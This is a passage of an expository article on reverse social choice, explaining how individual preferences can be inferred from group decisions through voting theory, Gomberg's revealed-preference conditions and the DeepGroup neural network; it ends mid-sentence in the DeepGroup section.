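# Reverse social choice: inferring members' preferences from group decisions

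## From group decisions back to members' preferences

Reverse social choice is the problem of inferring individual people's preferences from the decisions of groups they belonged to. The observer knows who was in each group and what the group decided, but not how anyone voted. Social choice theory works in the opposite direction, studying how the votes, preferences or judgments of many individuals combine into one collective result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France and, in its modern form, to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black.

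The staff of an office eat out together in changing groups. On Monday Ana, Ben and Carla go to a noodle bar. On Wednesday Ana and Dev go there too, and on Friday Carla and Eli have pizza. An observer who knows only this wants to infer where each of the five would go alone. Ana seems to prefer noodles, since both of her groups went to the noodle bar. But she could have wanted pizza both times. Ben and Carla could have outvoted her on Monday, Dev could have won a coin toss against her on Wednesday, and Eli, who also likes pizza, could have won one against Carla on Friday. This explanation depends on the results of two coin tosses. The observer has some reason to favour a simpler one that requires no tosses, in which Ana, Ben and Dev prefer noodles and Carla and Eli prefer pizza. Three dinners are too few to be sure, but more dinners in other combinations would help, as would knowing how the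 group settles its disagreements.

### From a profile to a decision

In voting theory, an *alternative* is one of the options a group chooses among. A *ranking* orders the alternatives from a person's favourite to their least favourite, without ties, and a *profile* is the list of every member's ranking. A *decision rule*, or aggregation rule, is a procedure that turns a profile into a group decision. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) defines a rule so that it may return several alternatives if they tie. A group that needs a single choice must then pick one of them, for instance by a random draw.

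The two rules that matter most for the reverse problem, plurality and Borda, are both *scoring rules*, which convert members' rankings into points and pick the alternative with the most points. *Plurality* gives one point to each member's first choice and none to the rest. *Borda* gives each alternative *m* minus its position in a ranking of *m* alternatives, so with three alternatives a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. In the notation of *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (2021), plurality is the list of points (1, 0, …, 0) and Borda is (*m*−1, *m*−2, …, 0).

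The two can differ for the same people. Suppose three members of a five-member group rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and the other two rank *b* over *c* over *a*.

| Alternative | Plurality points | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 |
| *b* | 2 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 |
| *c* | 0 | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

Plurality picks *a*, by 3 to 2. Borda picks *b*, because everyone ranks *b* first or second while two members put *a* last. The members' preferences are the same in both columns. An observer who hears that the group chose *b*, and mistakenly assumes that it used plurality, will falsely conclude that at least as many members have *b* as their favourite as have *a*. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Any inference from a decision back to the members' preferences therefore depends on some belief about the rule.

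### From a decision to the profiles behind it

One can picture a decision rule as a table, with a row for every possible profile and the resulting decision in the last column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives such a table for majority rule among three people who choose between two options. It has eight rows, and each option wins in four of them. Anyone who knows the votes can look up the decision, but the decision alone leaves four profiles possible.

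The table grows fast. Three alternatives allow six rankings, so three members have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. Suppose the group uses plurality, breaks ties at random, and has chosen *a*. How many of the 216 profiles could have produced this choice?

Plurality depends only on first places, which three members can distribute over three alternatives in 27 ways. Each of these patterns covers eight profiles, since every member can order the two remaining alternatives in two ways. Alternative *a* wins outright in seven patterns, or 56 profiles. In one of these patterns all three members put *a* first, and in the other six exactly two do and the third puts *b* or *c* first. In six more patterns the members have three different favourites, and *a* may win the draw that breaks the three-way tie. These patterns add 48 profiles, so 104 of the 216 profiles, nearly half, are compatible with the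 decision.

For someone interested in one particular member the position is, if anything, worse than that number suggests. Among the 104 profiles there are 24 in which the first member's favourite is *b* and another 24 in which it is *c*. All six rankings remain possible for every member. What the decision does change is how plausible each of them is, and to say by how much, the observer has to weigh the profiles. A profile with an outright majority for *a* always produces *a*, while a three-way tie produces it one time in three. The probability of the decision is then a sum over profiles:

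Pr(decision) = Σ Pr(profile) × Pr(decision | profile)

where the last factor is 1 for an outright win, 1/3 for a three-way tie and 0 for everything else. If all 216 profiles are equally likely beforehand, the sum for *a* is (56 + 48/3)/216, or one third, as it should be when nothing distinguishes the three alternatives.

Political scientists do the same calculation for real institutions. Marbach (2021), in *Analyzing decision records from committees*, computes the probability of a committee's decision by adding up the probabilities of all the vote profiles that could have produced it. For the United Nations Security Council, whose fifteen members he treats as voting either yes or no, 848 profiles lead to adoption of a proposal and 31,920 to rejection. The difference arises because a proposal needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others, and there are 848 ways to choose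 four or more supporters from ten. On this simplified account, an adoption shows that all five permanent members voted yes, whereas an observer cannot tell from a rejection alone how any particular member voted. How much an observer can learn from a decision may therefore depend heavily on the outcome, even when the rule and the membership stay the same.

Extra information about the vote rules out more profiles, as Marbach points out for the margin of a vote. If the three-member group announces that *a* won by three votes to none, only 8 of the 104 profiles remain possible. In all of them *a* is everyone's favourite, but the members' second choices are still unknown. If the group instead announces that there was a tie, 48 profiles remain possible, and the observer knows that the members have three different favourites but not whose is whose.

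Apart from ties, an aggregation rule gives one decision for each profile of members' preferences, but many profiles can lead to the same decision. Narrowing them down requires either more data, in the form of decisions by other groups with some of the same members, or assumptions about how preferences vary among people and how groups decide.

We cannot assume that each member shares the group's preferences, for a reason Condorcet already knew. Suppose a third of a group ranks *x* over *y* over *z*, another third ranks *y* over *z* over *x*, and the last third ranks *z* over *x* over *y*. Then two thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*. The majority's preferences form a cycle, though no member's do. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences*, also warn researchers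 who fit theories of individual decision making to pooled data that a group's aggregated preferences may bear little or no similarity to any member's, whatever the method of aggregation.

### The task, stated formally

Let *U* be a set of *n* people and *A* a set of *m* alternatives. The record consists of *l* groups *G*₁, …, *G*ₗ, each a subset of *U*, and one decision *d*ᵢ from *A* for each group *G*ᵢ. The observer assumes that every person has preferences over *A* and that some decision rule produced each *d*ᵢ from the preferences of the people in *G*ᵢ. The task is to estimate something about the preferences of one person, *u*, from the record alone.

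The target of the inference depends on its purpose. It may be *u*'s top choice or the whole ranking, which is far more demanding because ten alternatives allow only ten top choices but 3,628,800 rankings. When groups only decide yes or no, the natural target is a threshold. *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* (Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig, 2025) studies Swiss judges who hear asylum appeals in panels of three and publish a single decision without individual votes. It estimates, in effect, how strong an appeal has to be before each judge would grant it.

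The economist Andrei Gomberg described much the same problem before it had its present name. Gomberg (2012), in *Vote revelation*, imagines a Kremlin-watcher in Soviet times who wants to understand the Politburo. The watcher has no direct evidence of what its members want or how they settle matters, but can read their decisions in *Pravda* and see once a year, on the deck of Lenin's Mausoleum, who the members are. Gomberg grants that a single decision supports hardly any conclusion. He asks what becomes testable when an observer has many decisions by a committee whose membership changes. This question belongs to the economic tradition of revealed preference, in which one works back from choices to the preferences that could explain them.

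Gomberg records which alternatives each committee had before it as well as what it chose. This matters because a group that picks noodles on a street with two restaurants reveals less than a group that picks them on a street with twenty. He also assumes that a person's vote does not depend on who else is in the committee, so Ana wants noodles as much with Dev as with Ben and Carla, and votes accordingly. He calls this an extremely strong condition. It excludes strategic voting, as well as people who care about their companions' enjoyment or who know something the others do not. Without some such assumption, though, it is hard to see how evidence from one evening could bear on another, because Ana's preferences on Monday and Wednesday would be two separate unknowns.

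Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari (2021), two computer scientists at Ontario Tech University, introduced the name "reverse social choice", in this sense, in *DeepGroup*. *DeepGroup* addresses the broader problem of estimating, from the past decisions of some groups, how likely any other group is to choose each alternative. Reverse social choice is the special case in which the other group has one member. Under both plurality and Borda, a group of one gets its member's favourite, so a forecast of what Ana would decide as a group of one is an estimate of her top choice. A single model, in their case a neural network, can therefore serve for both groups and individuals. Used in this way, the method yields a top choice but leaves open whether the rest of the ranking is right.

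Several neighbouring problems use similar data and are easy to confuse with reverse social choice. *Group decision prediction*, the other special case that Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari single out, starts from the same record but forecasts what a new group of several people will decide. In learning a decision rule, the preferences are known and the rule is unknown. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) studies neural networks that learn to pick winners from complete profiles, and *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (2025) studies how many examples such learning takes. Most work on group recommendation combines members' tastes that are already known or separately estimated, as in *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023), where the input is each member's own ratings of the options. The preference inference in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference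 Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) aims to fill in people's missing votes on some propositions from individual votes that the analyst can see, whereas in reverse social choice the analyst sees no individual votes.

### Who wants the answer

Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari give two reasons for inferring members' preferences from group decisions. The more benign one is to improve preference learning. A service that recommends restaurants or holidays may lack a person's own ratings, because the person never gave any or keeps them confidential, but may still be able to see on social platforms where the person went with friends or family. Those group decisions are then its only evidence of the person's preferences.

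The other reason is to measure privacy leakage, meaning how much an outsider can learn about people who meant to keep their views private. Their example is a committee that rules on something sensitive, such as a promotion. The members may never disclose how they voted, but the committee's decisions and membership are public. If someone who sits on several such committees leaves a recognisable trace in the committees' decisions, the secret ballot protects that person less than it seems to. More accurate inference means less privacy, and the accuracy of the best available method gives a lower bound on the exposure.

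Election results can reveal individual votes in a similar but simpler way. Authorities publish vote counts for small areas, and *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023) examines when these counts reveal how someone voted. If everyone in a reporting unit voted for the same candidate, anyone who knows that a person voted there knows that person's vote, just as a three-to-none result reveals every vote in the three-member group. Other things equal, this is more likely in smaller units. One defence is to add randomness to the published outcome, so that no single ballot makes much difference to what outsiders see, but in a close election this can produce the wrong winner. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for several common rules including plurality, the protected result can match the true one with high probability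 only if the margin of victory is above some minimum.

Researchers who study courts and committees often infer members' preferences from group decisions because no better data exist. Hangartner and colleagues list several civil-law countries, including Germany, France and Italy, where courts commonly issue collective decisions without indicating who disagreed. Marbach reports that only six of the 93 central banks that answered a Bank of England questionnaire in the 1990s published their voting records.

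## When group decisions can identify a member's preferences

Seeing more dinners would help an observer of the five colleagues only if the group of diners changed. If the same five ate together every Friday for a year, the fifty-two decisions would reveal little more about Ana than the first one did. An observer should therefore check whether the recorded decisions could identify a member's preferences, even in principle, before trying to estimate them.

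Econometricians call this the question of identification. For a given decision rule and list of groups, a member's preference is *identifiable* if it is the same in every profile that would produce the same decisions as the true one, however often each group decides. Where groups break ties at random, these profiles must also produce the decisions with the same frequencies. If the member's preference differs between these profiles, the observer cannot determine it with more data of the same kind or a better method. The observer can still make an educated guess, but it will depend on assumptions about what people tend to like.

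### One group, many questions

Economists usually learn about a person's preferences by varying the options and seeing what the person picks from each menu. This method reveals little about the members of a group whose membership never changes. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of group preferences, even if every member has a consistent ranking. A pattern consists of one result for every pair of alternatives, either a majority for one of them or a tie.

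The proof constructs a suitable group, two voters at a time. Take a pair in which *a* is supposed to beat *b*, and list the remaining alternatives in any order as *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ. Add one voter with the ranking

*a*, *b*, *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₖ

and another with the ranking

*c*ₖ, …, *c*₂, *c*₁, *a*, *b*.

The two added voters both prefer *a* to *b*, which gives *a* a lead of two votes. One ranks *a* and *b* above all the remaining options, the other ranks them below, and they rank the remaining options in opposite orders. They therefore disagree on every other pair, and their votes on those pairs cancel. Since each addition affects only one contest, one can produce the whole pattern by adding two such voters for each pair of options, or none where the pattern has a tie.

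An appendix to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives an example with four alternatives. It uses two voters for each of the six pairs, or twelve in total. The two voters for *a* over *b* have the rankings *abcd* and *dcab*. Three alternatives require only six voters, for example when *x* should beat *y*, *y* should beat *z*, and *z* should beat *x*.

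| Desired result | One voter | The other voter |
|---|---|---|
| *x* beats *y* | *x y z* | *z x y* |
| *y* beats *z* | *y z x* | *x y z* |
| *z* beats *x* | *z x y* | *y z x* |

Each of three rankings occurs twice among the six members, so this is Condorcet's cyclical profile again. Every pairwise contest ends four to two.

The construction raises the same problem when the majority decisions form a consistent ranking. If *x* is to beat *z* instead, the voters in the last row have the rankings *x z y* and *y x z*. The majority then prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *x* to *z*, as it would if all six members had the ranking *x y z*, but only two do. Two others put *y* first and one puts *z* first. An observer who knows only the three decisions cannot distinguish this divided group from a unanimous one.

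If the rule treats all members alike, two members of a fixed group could exchange their rankings without changing any decision. So even an observer who knew all six rankings could not tell from the decisions which member held which ranking.

Publishing the size of each majority would not solve the problem. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) reviews a refinement by Debord, which assigns several voters instead of one to each of McGarvey's two rankings. A lead of ten votes requires five voters with each ranking. In this way, a large enough group can produce any combination of even-numbered margins.

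Other ways of voting have the same defect. Kalai (2004), in *Social Indeterminacy*, extended McGarvey's theorem from simple majority to a broad class of voting systems in which no individual has much power. Nehring and Pivato (2010), in *Incoherent majorities*, show that for many sets of logically connected propositions, separate majority votes on each can yield any combination of answers, including contradictory ones. Longer menus add only a few restrictions. According to *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022), hidden ballots can explain any record of choices in which a group that chooses an option from a long menu also chooses it from every shorter version of that menu that contains it. This is true whatever share of the ballots an option needs, short of all of them.

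McGarvey uses many voters, but real committees are small. As the number of alternatives rises, the number of possible patterns grows faster than the number of profiles that a group of fixed size can have, so eventually the group cannot produce some patterns. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, checked by computer how soon this happens. Three members can produce every pattern without ties on up to seven alternatives, and five members can do so on up to ten. A panel of three would thus have to decide all 28 pairs among eight alternatives before its decisions could contradict majority voting, and even then only 96 of the 6,880 structurally different patterns would do so. Gomberg mentions a related result about individuals whose choices reflect several competing "selves", and remarks that it might let the Kremlin-watcher infer a minimum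 number of Politburo members whose views mattered, but the watcher would still not know which members they were.

### Changing the membership

Four judges, A, B, C and D, consider the same question in panels of three. Each panel chooses *a* or *b* by majority vote, and each judge votes the same way on every panel. Panel ABC chooses *a*, and panel ABD chooses *b*.

The only difference between the panels is that D has replaced C. If A and B agreed, they would have outvoted the third judge both times, and the two decisions would be the same. So A and B disagree, which makes the third judge *pivotal*, meaning that a change in that judge's vote would change the decision. C therefore wants *a* and D wants *b*, but the observer does not yet know which option A and B each want. Then a third panel, ACD, chooses *a*. The votes of C and D cancel, so A must want *a*, and B, who disagrees with A, wants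 *b*.

The four judges could have voted in sixteen different ways. The decision by judges A, B and C left eight possibilities, the decision by A, B and D left two, and the decision by A, C and D left one, so the three public outcomes together revealed all four secret votes.

The observer was lucky, though, because three decisions between two alternatives can turn out in only eight ways, too few to distinguish sixteen profiles. The table shows what the observer would have learned from half of them. The rest are mirror images, with *a* and *b* exchanged.

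| ABC | ABD | ACD | What the judges may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *a* | all want *a*, or all but one do (five profiles) |
| *a* | *a* | *b* | A and B want *a*, C and D want *b* |
| *a* | *b* | *a* | A and C want *a*, B and D want *b* |
| *b* | *a* | *a* | A and D want *a*, B and C want *b* |

If the judges divide two against two, three panels reveal every vote. If they divide in any other way, five profiles remain possible, and the decision of the fourth panel, BCD, would not reduce that number. Whether preferences can be identified therefore depends on the preferences themselves as well as on who sits with whom, so an observer may be unable to tell in advance whether the data will be good enough.

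Some institutions produce records of this kind. *Revealed votes* (Gomberg 2018, *Social Choice and Welfare*) gives the example of Colombia's nine-member Constitutional Court, which randomly assigns certain constitutional complaints to 84 overlapping panels of three. Most courts decide different cases on different days, so a change in the decision may be due to the case rather than the replacement of a judge. The method that Hangartner and colleagues developed for court panels therefore requires that judges be assigned repeatedly, on grounds unrelated to the cases.

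### Members whom the decisions cannot reveal

After the first two panels, the disagreement between A and B had revealed C's and D's votes, but not how A and B had each voted. Had A and B continued to sit together, with a different third judge each time, the observer would have learned every newcomer's vote, because each would have been pivotal. Yet A and B could have swapped votes without changing any decision. Under any rule that treats members alike, the observer can at best learn what two people who always appear together want as a pair. The observer could distinguish A from B only after a panel that included A but not B.

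Separate appearances are necessary to identify a member's preferences, but may not be enough. Suppose five judges sit in panels of three, and all ten possible panels have decided. Four judges want *a* and the fifth wants *b*. Whenever the fifth judge sits, the other two panel members outvote them. All ten panels therefore choose *a*, just as they would if all five judges wanted *a*.

A single dissenter is never pivotal, so the decisions don't reveal whether there is one. Six profiles are compatible with the ten decisions, one in which all five judges want *a* and five in which a single judge does not. Repeating the ten panels a thousand times would not eliminate any of them. If all profiles were equally likely beforehand, each judge now wants *a* with probability 5/6. An observer who infers that all five want *a* will be wrong about the dissenter, if there is one, and right about everyone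 else.

If a second judge dissents, the panels' decisions identify both dissenters. The three panels on which both sit choose *b*, the other seven choose *a*, and only the dissenters sit on all three panels that choose *b*. Of the 32 ways in which five judges can divide, the ten panels' decisions fully reveal the 20 in which the minority has two members and leave the other 12 in doubt.

When panels decide by majority vote, larger panels hide larger minorities. If only two people in the pool dissent, they can never win on a panel of five, however large the pool is. On a panel of nine, four dissenters can never win. A similar problem arises when AI developers merge many people's ratings of a model's answers.

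Smaller groups reveal more, provided they break ties at random. Two people who agree always choose the same alternative, while the decision of two who disagree varies from one occasion to the next. Among any three people choosing between two alternatives, at least two must agree, so if every pair decides often enough, the observer will find a pair whose decision never varies and can then compare everyone else with either of its members. The lone dissenter among the five judges would be easy to find this way, as the only person whose decisions vary in every pair. A few decisions may not be enough, since a pair that disagrees will still choose *a* five times in a row with probability 1/32.

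This depends on the coin toss. If pairs that disagree always default to *a*, perhaps because it is the status quo, the dissenter again cannot be identified from the group decisions.

### Testing a theory of how committees decide

Overlapping groups also let the observer check the assumptions behind the inference. In the example of the four judges, B and D want *b*, so the panel BCD should also choose *b*. If it chose *a*, no profile would fit all four decisions, and at least one assumption would be false. The four panels' decisions can combine in sixteen ways, and eight of these cannot occur if the panels decide by majority and each judge's vote is constant.

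Gomberg developed checks of this kind into a general theory, starting with a short note in 2011. He calls the record of committees, menus and choices, including ties, a *committee choice structure*. A decision rule *rationalises* the structure if, for at least one profile of preferences, it would have produced every recorded choice. Gomberg studies which structures a given rule can rationalise.

The 2011 note covers scoring rules without specifying a particular one. Members award points according to their rankings, regardless of who else is present. The observer does not see the points, but if a committee chooses *x* when *y* was available and the two did not tie, *x* must have received more points than *y* from that committee. Every decision yields such comparisons.

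Because points add up, the observer can combine the comparisons. If two committees with no member in common both choose *x*, a joint meeting of all their members must choose *x* too. Social choice theorists call this property *reinforcement*. The observer can also use subtraction to learn about groups that never met on their own. If a committee chooses *x*, then chooses *y* after new members join, the new members must together have given more points to *y* than to *x*.

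Gomberg's main condition, the *Committee Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or CARP, requires that the comparisons for any one committee never form a cycle. His example has three committees, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, and a fourth group, *T*, which joins each of them in turn. The four groups have no members in common.

| Committee | Its choice alone | Its choice with *T* | What *T*'s points must be |
|---|---|---|---|
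| *S*₁ | *a* | *b* | more for *b* than for *a* |
| *S*₂ | *b* | *c* | more for *c* than for *b* |
| *S*₃ | *c* | *a* | more for *a* than for *c* |

No three numbers can satisfy all the conditions in the last column. So if *T*'s members give the same points each time, no scoring rule, including plurality and Borda, could have produced these six decisions. Point totals cannot form a cycle, although majority preferences in a fixed group can, as McGarvey's voters show. This is why a record of decisions under changing membership can rule out a scoring rule even when the alternatives stay the same.

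The note proves that every committee choice structure produced by sincere scoring satisfies CARP. (Where the record reveals an individual's own preferences, for instance because someone decided alone, those must also be free of cycles.) The converse fails, as Gomberg shows with another example. Suppose groups *T*₁ and *T*₂ each choose *a*. When each is joined with a third group, *S*₁, *T*₁ still chooses *a* but *T*₂ switches to *b*, so *T*₁ must favour *a* over *b* by more points than *T*₂ does. When each is instead joined with a fourth group, *S*₂, *T*₂ still chooses *a* but *T*₁ switches to *b*, so *T*₂ must favour *a* by more points than *T*₁ does. These conclusions contradict each other, so sincere scoring cannot have produced the decisions. The decisions still satisfy CARP because it only compares alternatives within a committee, not how strongly different committees favour *a*.

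*Revealed votes* supplies the missing condition for choices between two alternatives under *weighted majority*, where each member votes for one alternative and votes may have different weights that the observer doesn't know. The condition, *strong reinforcement*, applies to two equally long lists of committees in which each person appears as often on one list as on the other. Each committee on the first list is paired with one on the second, and pairs in which both committees tie are set aside. Strong reinforcement rules out any record in which the committee from the first list leans further towards *a* than its partner in every remaining pair, for example by choosing *a* where its partner chooses *b*.

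This is because, if everyone appears equally often in both lists, the total weight behind *a* is the same in both, so the groups in one list cannot all lean further towards *a* than the groups in the other. In the example with *T*₁ and *T*₂, the first list contains *S*₁ with *T*₁ and *S*₂ with *T*₂, which both choose *a*. The second list contains the same people regrouped as *S*₁ with *T*₂ and *S*₂ with *T*₁, which both choose *b*.

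Gomberg gives a smaller example with three people. Each pair chooses *b*, but all three together choose *a*. Ordinary reinforcement does not apply, because it covers only committees with no member in common, and any two of these pairs share a member. But if *b* has more weight than *a* in each pair, it also has more weight in the sum of the three pairs, which counts each person exactly twice. So *b* should have won when all three met.

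The theorem is that a weighted majority rule can rationalise a record if and only if the record satisfies strong reinforcement. One direction is the bookkeeping argument. For the other, Gomberg gives each person *j* an unknown number *w*ⱼ, which is positive if the person wants *a* and negative if the person wants *b*, and whose size is the weight of the vote. Each decision then becomes a linear condition:

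- if committee *S* chose *a*, the sum of *w*ⱼ over its members is greater than 0
- if *S* chose *b*, the sum is less than 0
- if *S* tied, the sum equals 0

The theorem of the alternative, a standard result on linear inequalities, guarantees that either suitable numbers exist or some combination of the conditions adds up to a contradiction. If there is a contradiction, the number of times each condition enters the combination determines how often to put each committee on the lists, and those lists violate strong reinforcement. The mathematics comes from a 1959 study of when judgements that one event is at least as likely as another can correspond to numerical probabilities.

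Requiring equal votes restricts the possible decisions further. If one person chooses *a* when deciding alone, two others each choose *b* when deciding alone, and all three together choose *a*, ordinary majority voting cannot explain the result, but weighted majority voting can if the first person's vote counts for three. With more than two alternatives, Gomberg assigns an unknown number to each combination of person and alternative and obtains a similar system of inequalities. A computer can check whether the system has a solution, though the condition no longer has such a simple interpretation. This applies when all committees face the same alternatives. When the alternatives vary as well, his papers give only necessary conditions.

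*Revealed votes* also characterises *unanimity with a default*, the rule under which a criminal jury acquits unless every juror votes to convict. A record of decisions consistent with this rule must have two properties. If two committees make the same choice, their union must make it too. And if adding members changes a committee's decision, adding more must never change it back, because the default stands once anyone who favours it has joined. These properties are also sufficient when the record contains the union of any two committees in it. When some unions never met, as with panels of fixed size, the observer must first infer what they would have decided.

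In one of Gomberg's examples, four people meet in pairs. Pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} choose *b*, while pairs {1, 3} and {1, 4} choose *a*. If the default were *b*, the choices of *a* would show that 1, 3 and 4 all want *a*, and then 3 and 4 could not have chosen *b*. If the default were *a*, the choices of *b* would show that everybody wants *b*, and then 1 and 3 could not have chosen *a*. So the observer can reject the rule without knowing the default.

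### What a failed test refutes and a passed test leaves open

If a record violates one of these conditions, at least one assumption is wrong. The committee may have used a different rule, or its members may have voted differently depending on who else was on the committee. When the law prescribes the rule and the observer trusts that the committee followed it, the members' votes are the likelier problem, so Gomberg proposes using his conditions to test whether members vote sincerely. If a record fails the test, he suggests looking for the smallest set of people whose votes must have depended on who else was on the committee for the record to fit the rule. Without this restriction, any record could be explained by letting everyone's votes vary.

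A member's vote may depend on who else is in the group for honest reasons, as when a juror defers to another who understood the medical evidence better. Judges also talk to each other before they vote. Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2016), in *Can Words Get in the Way?*, modelled such deliberation in US appellate courts and found that the judges' preferences were only *partially identified*, meaning that even an ideal record would only narrow them down to a range of possibilities. A vote may also reflect a belief instead of a preference. A judge may grant more appeals because she is generous or because she believes that most applicants tell the truth. In the model of *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021), these two explanations have the same testable consequences as long as the facts the members are trying to establish do not change over time.

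A passed test means that at least one profile fits the record, but there may be many others. The ten panels that all chose *a* satisfy every condition for majority voting, but six profiles fit their decisions. An observer may learn little when the groups agree too much, because only disagreement among groups can show that a member was pivotal.

To find out whether the record identifies one member's preference, the observer has to extend Gomberg's tests. The observer first supposes that Ana wants *a* and looks for a profile that fits all the decisions, then repeats the search supposing that she wants *b*. If both searches succeed, the record does not identify her preference. If only one succeeds, her preference is the one supposed in that search. If neither succeeds, the assumptions are wrong. For a weighted majority, each search means solving Gomberg's inequalities with the sign of Ana's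 number fixed, which computers can do quickly even for large records.

The preferences we infer may depend on the voting rule we assume. Suppose panels ABC, ABD and ACD choose *a*, *b* and *a*, respectively. If all votes are equal, we can infer that A wants *a* and B wants *b*. But if C's vote counts for three, the same decisions are possible when A wants *b* and B wants *a*. ABC would choose *a* by four to one, ABD would choose *b* by two to one, and ACD would choose *a* by three to two. If all the weights are unknown, C's preference is uncertain too. For example, if A's vote counts for ten, B's for four, C's for one and D's for seven, the panels would make the same decisions if A wanted *a* and the other three wanted *b*.

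## How a neural network learns members' preferences from group decisions

Gomberg's inequalities show what a record implies about Ana when everyone votes the same way each time and the observer knows the kind of rule. Most records leave many profiles possible, and with thousands of people there are too many to check one by one. DeepGroup, the model that Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari introduced in 2021, uses a neural network to find a plausible one. The network is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers. A computer starts with random values and changes them little by little until the formula roughly reproduces the recorded decisions. The observer then applies the same formula to a group of one to estimate that person's preferences.

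### From a group to a score

DeepGroup represents each person and each alternative by an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned from the data. In the experiments, each list had 64 entries. The entries have no preset meaning, and the model has no other information about anyone, such as age or past purchases. Let *U*ₚ be the embedding of person *p* and *V*ⱼ that of alternative *a*ⱼ.

To estimate how likely a group *G* is to choose *a*ⱼ, the model first merges the members' embeddings into a single list *q* by averaging each entry:

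*q* = (1/|*G*|) Σ *U*ₚ, summed over the members *p* of *G*

It then puts *q* and *V*ⱼ end to end, which makes 128 numbers, and passes them through four layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights *W*, adds constants *b* and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*W*₁[*q*, *V*ⱼ] + *b*₁)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*W*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂), and likewise for *h*₃ and *h*₄

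The layers produce 64, 32, 16 and 8 numbers in turn. A last step combines these eight into one number *x*, and the sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns *x* into a score *ŷ* between 0 and 1. The network predicts that the group will choose the alternative with the highest score.

A group has no natural order, so the prediction must not change when the computer lists Ben before Ana. The first layer also needs the same number of inputs whether two people have dinner or ten. Averaging the members' representations meets both requirements. So does adding them, which is the general design in *Deep Sets* (2017), where a network then processes the sum. Averaging has another advantage for voting. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) points out that a collection and several copies of it have the same average. Plurality and Borda are similar, because duplicating every member doubles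 all the points and leaves the winner unchanged.

The average can also hold all the information needed to apply a scoring rule. For plurality, each person's embedding could have a 1 for their favourite alternative and a 0 for every other. The average would then contain each alternative's share of the vote, and the remaining layers would only have to find the largest share. For Borda, the embedding could hold the points the person gives each alternative. DeepGroup can therefore represent a correct solution under either rule, though training may end at a different one that fits the same decisions.

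Different groups can have the same average. If one entry is 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben, their average is 0.5, the same as for two people who both have 0.5. Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari therefore suggest a *mean-max-min* variant, which records the average, largest and smallest value of each entry. This makes *q* three times as long, and *q* then also reflects how far apart the members are.

Even this variant does not distinguish every pair of groups. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (2020) proves that telling apart all collections of *n* real numbers takes at least *n* continuous summaries. When embeddings have several entries, the variant can fail even for groups of two. For example, a pair with embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1) has the same average, maximum and minimum as a pair with (0, 1) and (1, 0). Such exact matches are unlikely, though, when each embedding has 64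 entries with random starting values. Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari use the plain average in their experiments and do not report how much the variant would improve on it.

### Fitting the recorded decisions

Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the record. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if group *G*ᵢ chose *a*ⱼ and 0 if it did not, and let *ŷ*ᵢⱼ be the model's score for that pair. DeepGroup uses the *cross-entropy loss*:

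*L* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ [*y*ᵢⱼ ln *ŷ*ᵢⱼ + (1 − *y*ᵢⱼ) ln(1 − *ŷ*ᵢⱼ)]

If a group chose noodles and the model gave noodles 0.7, pizza 0.2 and curry 0.1, this decision adds −(ln 0.7 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9), or about 0.69, to the loss. If the scores for noodles and pizza were swapped, it would add 2.92. Minimising this loss chooses the numbers that make the recorded decisions most probable, if each alternative is treated as a separate yes-or-no question. The scores for one group therefore need not add up to 1, although the group makes only one choice.

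At each step, the computer calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss. This list of effects is the *gradient*. The computer then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Sajadi Ghaemmaghami and Salehi-Abari went through their data 100 times, using up to 4,096 group-alternative pairs per step. During training they switched off a random fifth of the units in the hidden layers, a technique called dropout that makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples.

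The network may memorise the group decisions without learning members' preferences. The embeddings of 5,000 people contain 320,000 adjustable numbers, but if groups average six members and everyone joins 20 of them, there are about 16,700 decisions to fit. Many settings of the numbers could reproduce these decisions, including some that have little to do with what the members want.

A more explicit approach would model each member's vote. *Learning from Aggregate Observations* (2020) develops maximum likelihood estimation for data in which only sets of examples have labels. Applied to committees, it would estimate each member's voting probabilities using Marbach's sum over the possible vote profiles, which requires a known decision rule. DeepGroup needs no rule because it predicts the decision directly from the averaged embeddings. As a result, though, nothing in its training forces the score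 of a one-person group to match that person's preference.

### How averaging tells people apart

The training data never say who voted for what, so it may seem puzzling that the members of a group could end up with different estimated preferences. The gradient explains how it happens. Because *q* is an average, the effect of a member's embedding on the loss from one group's decision is

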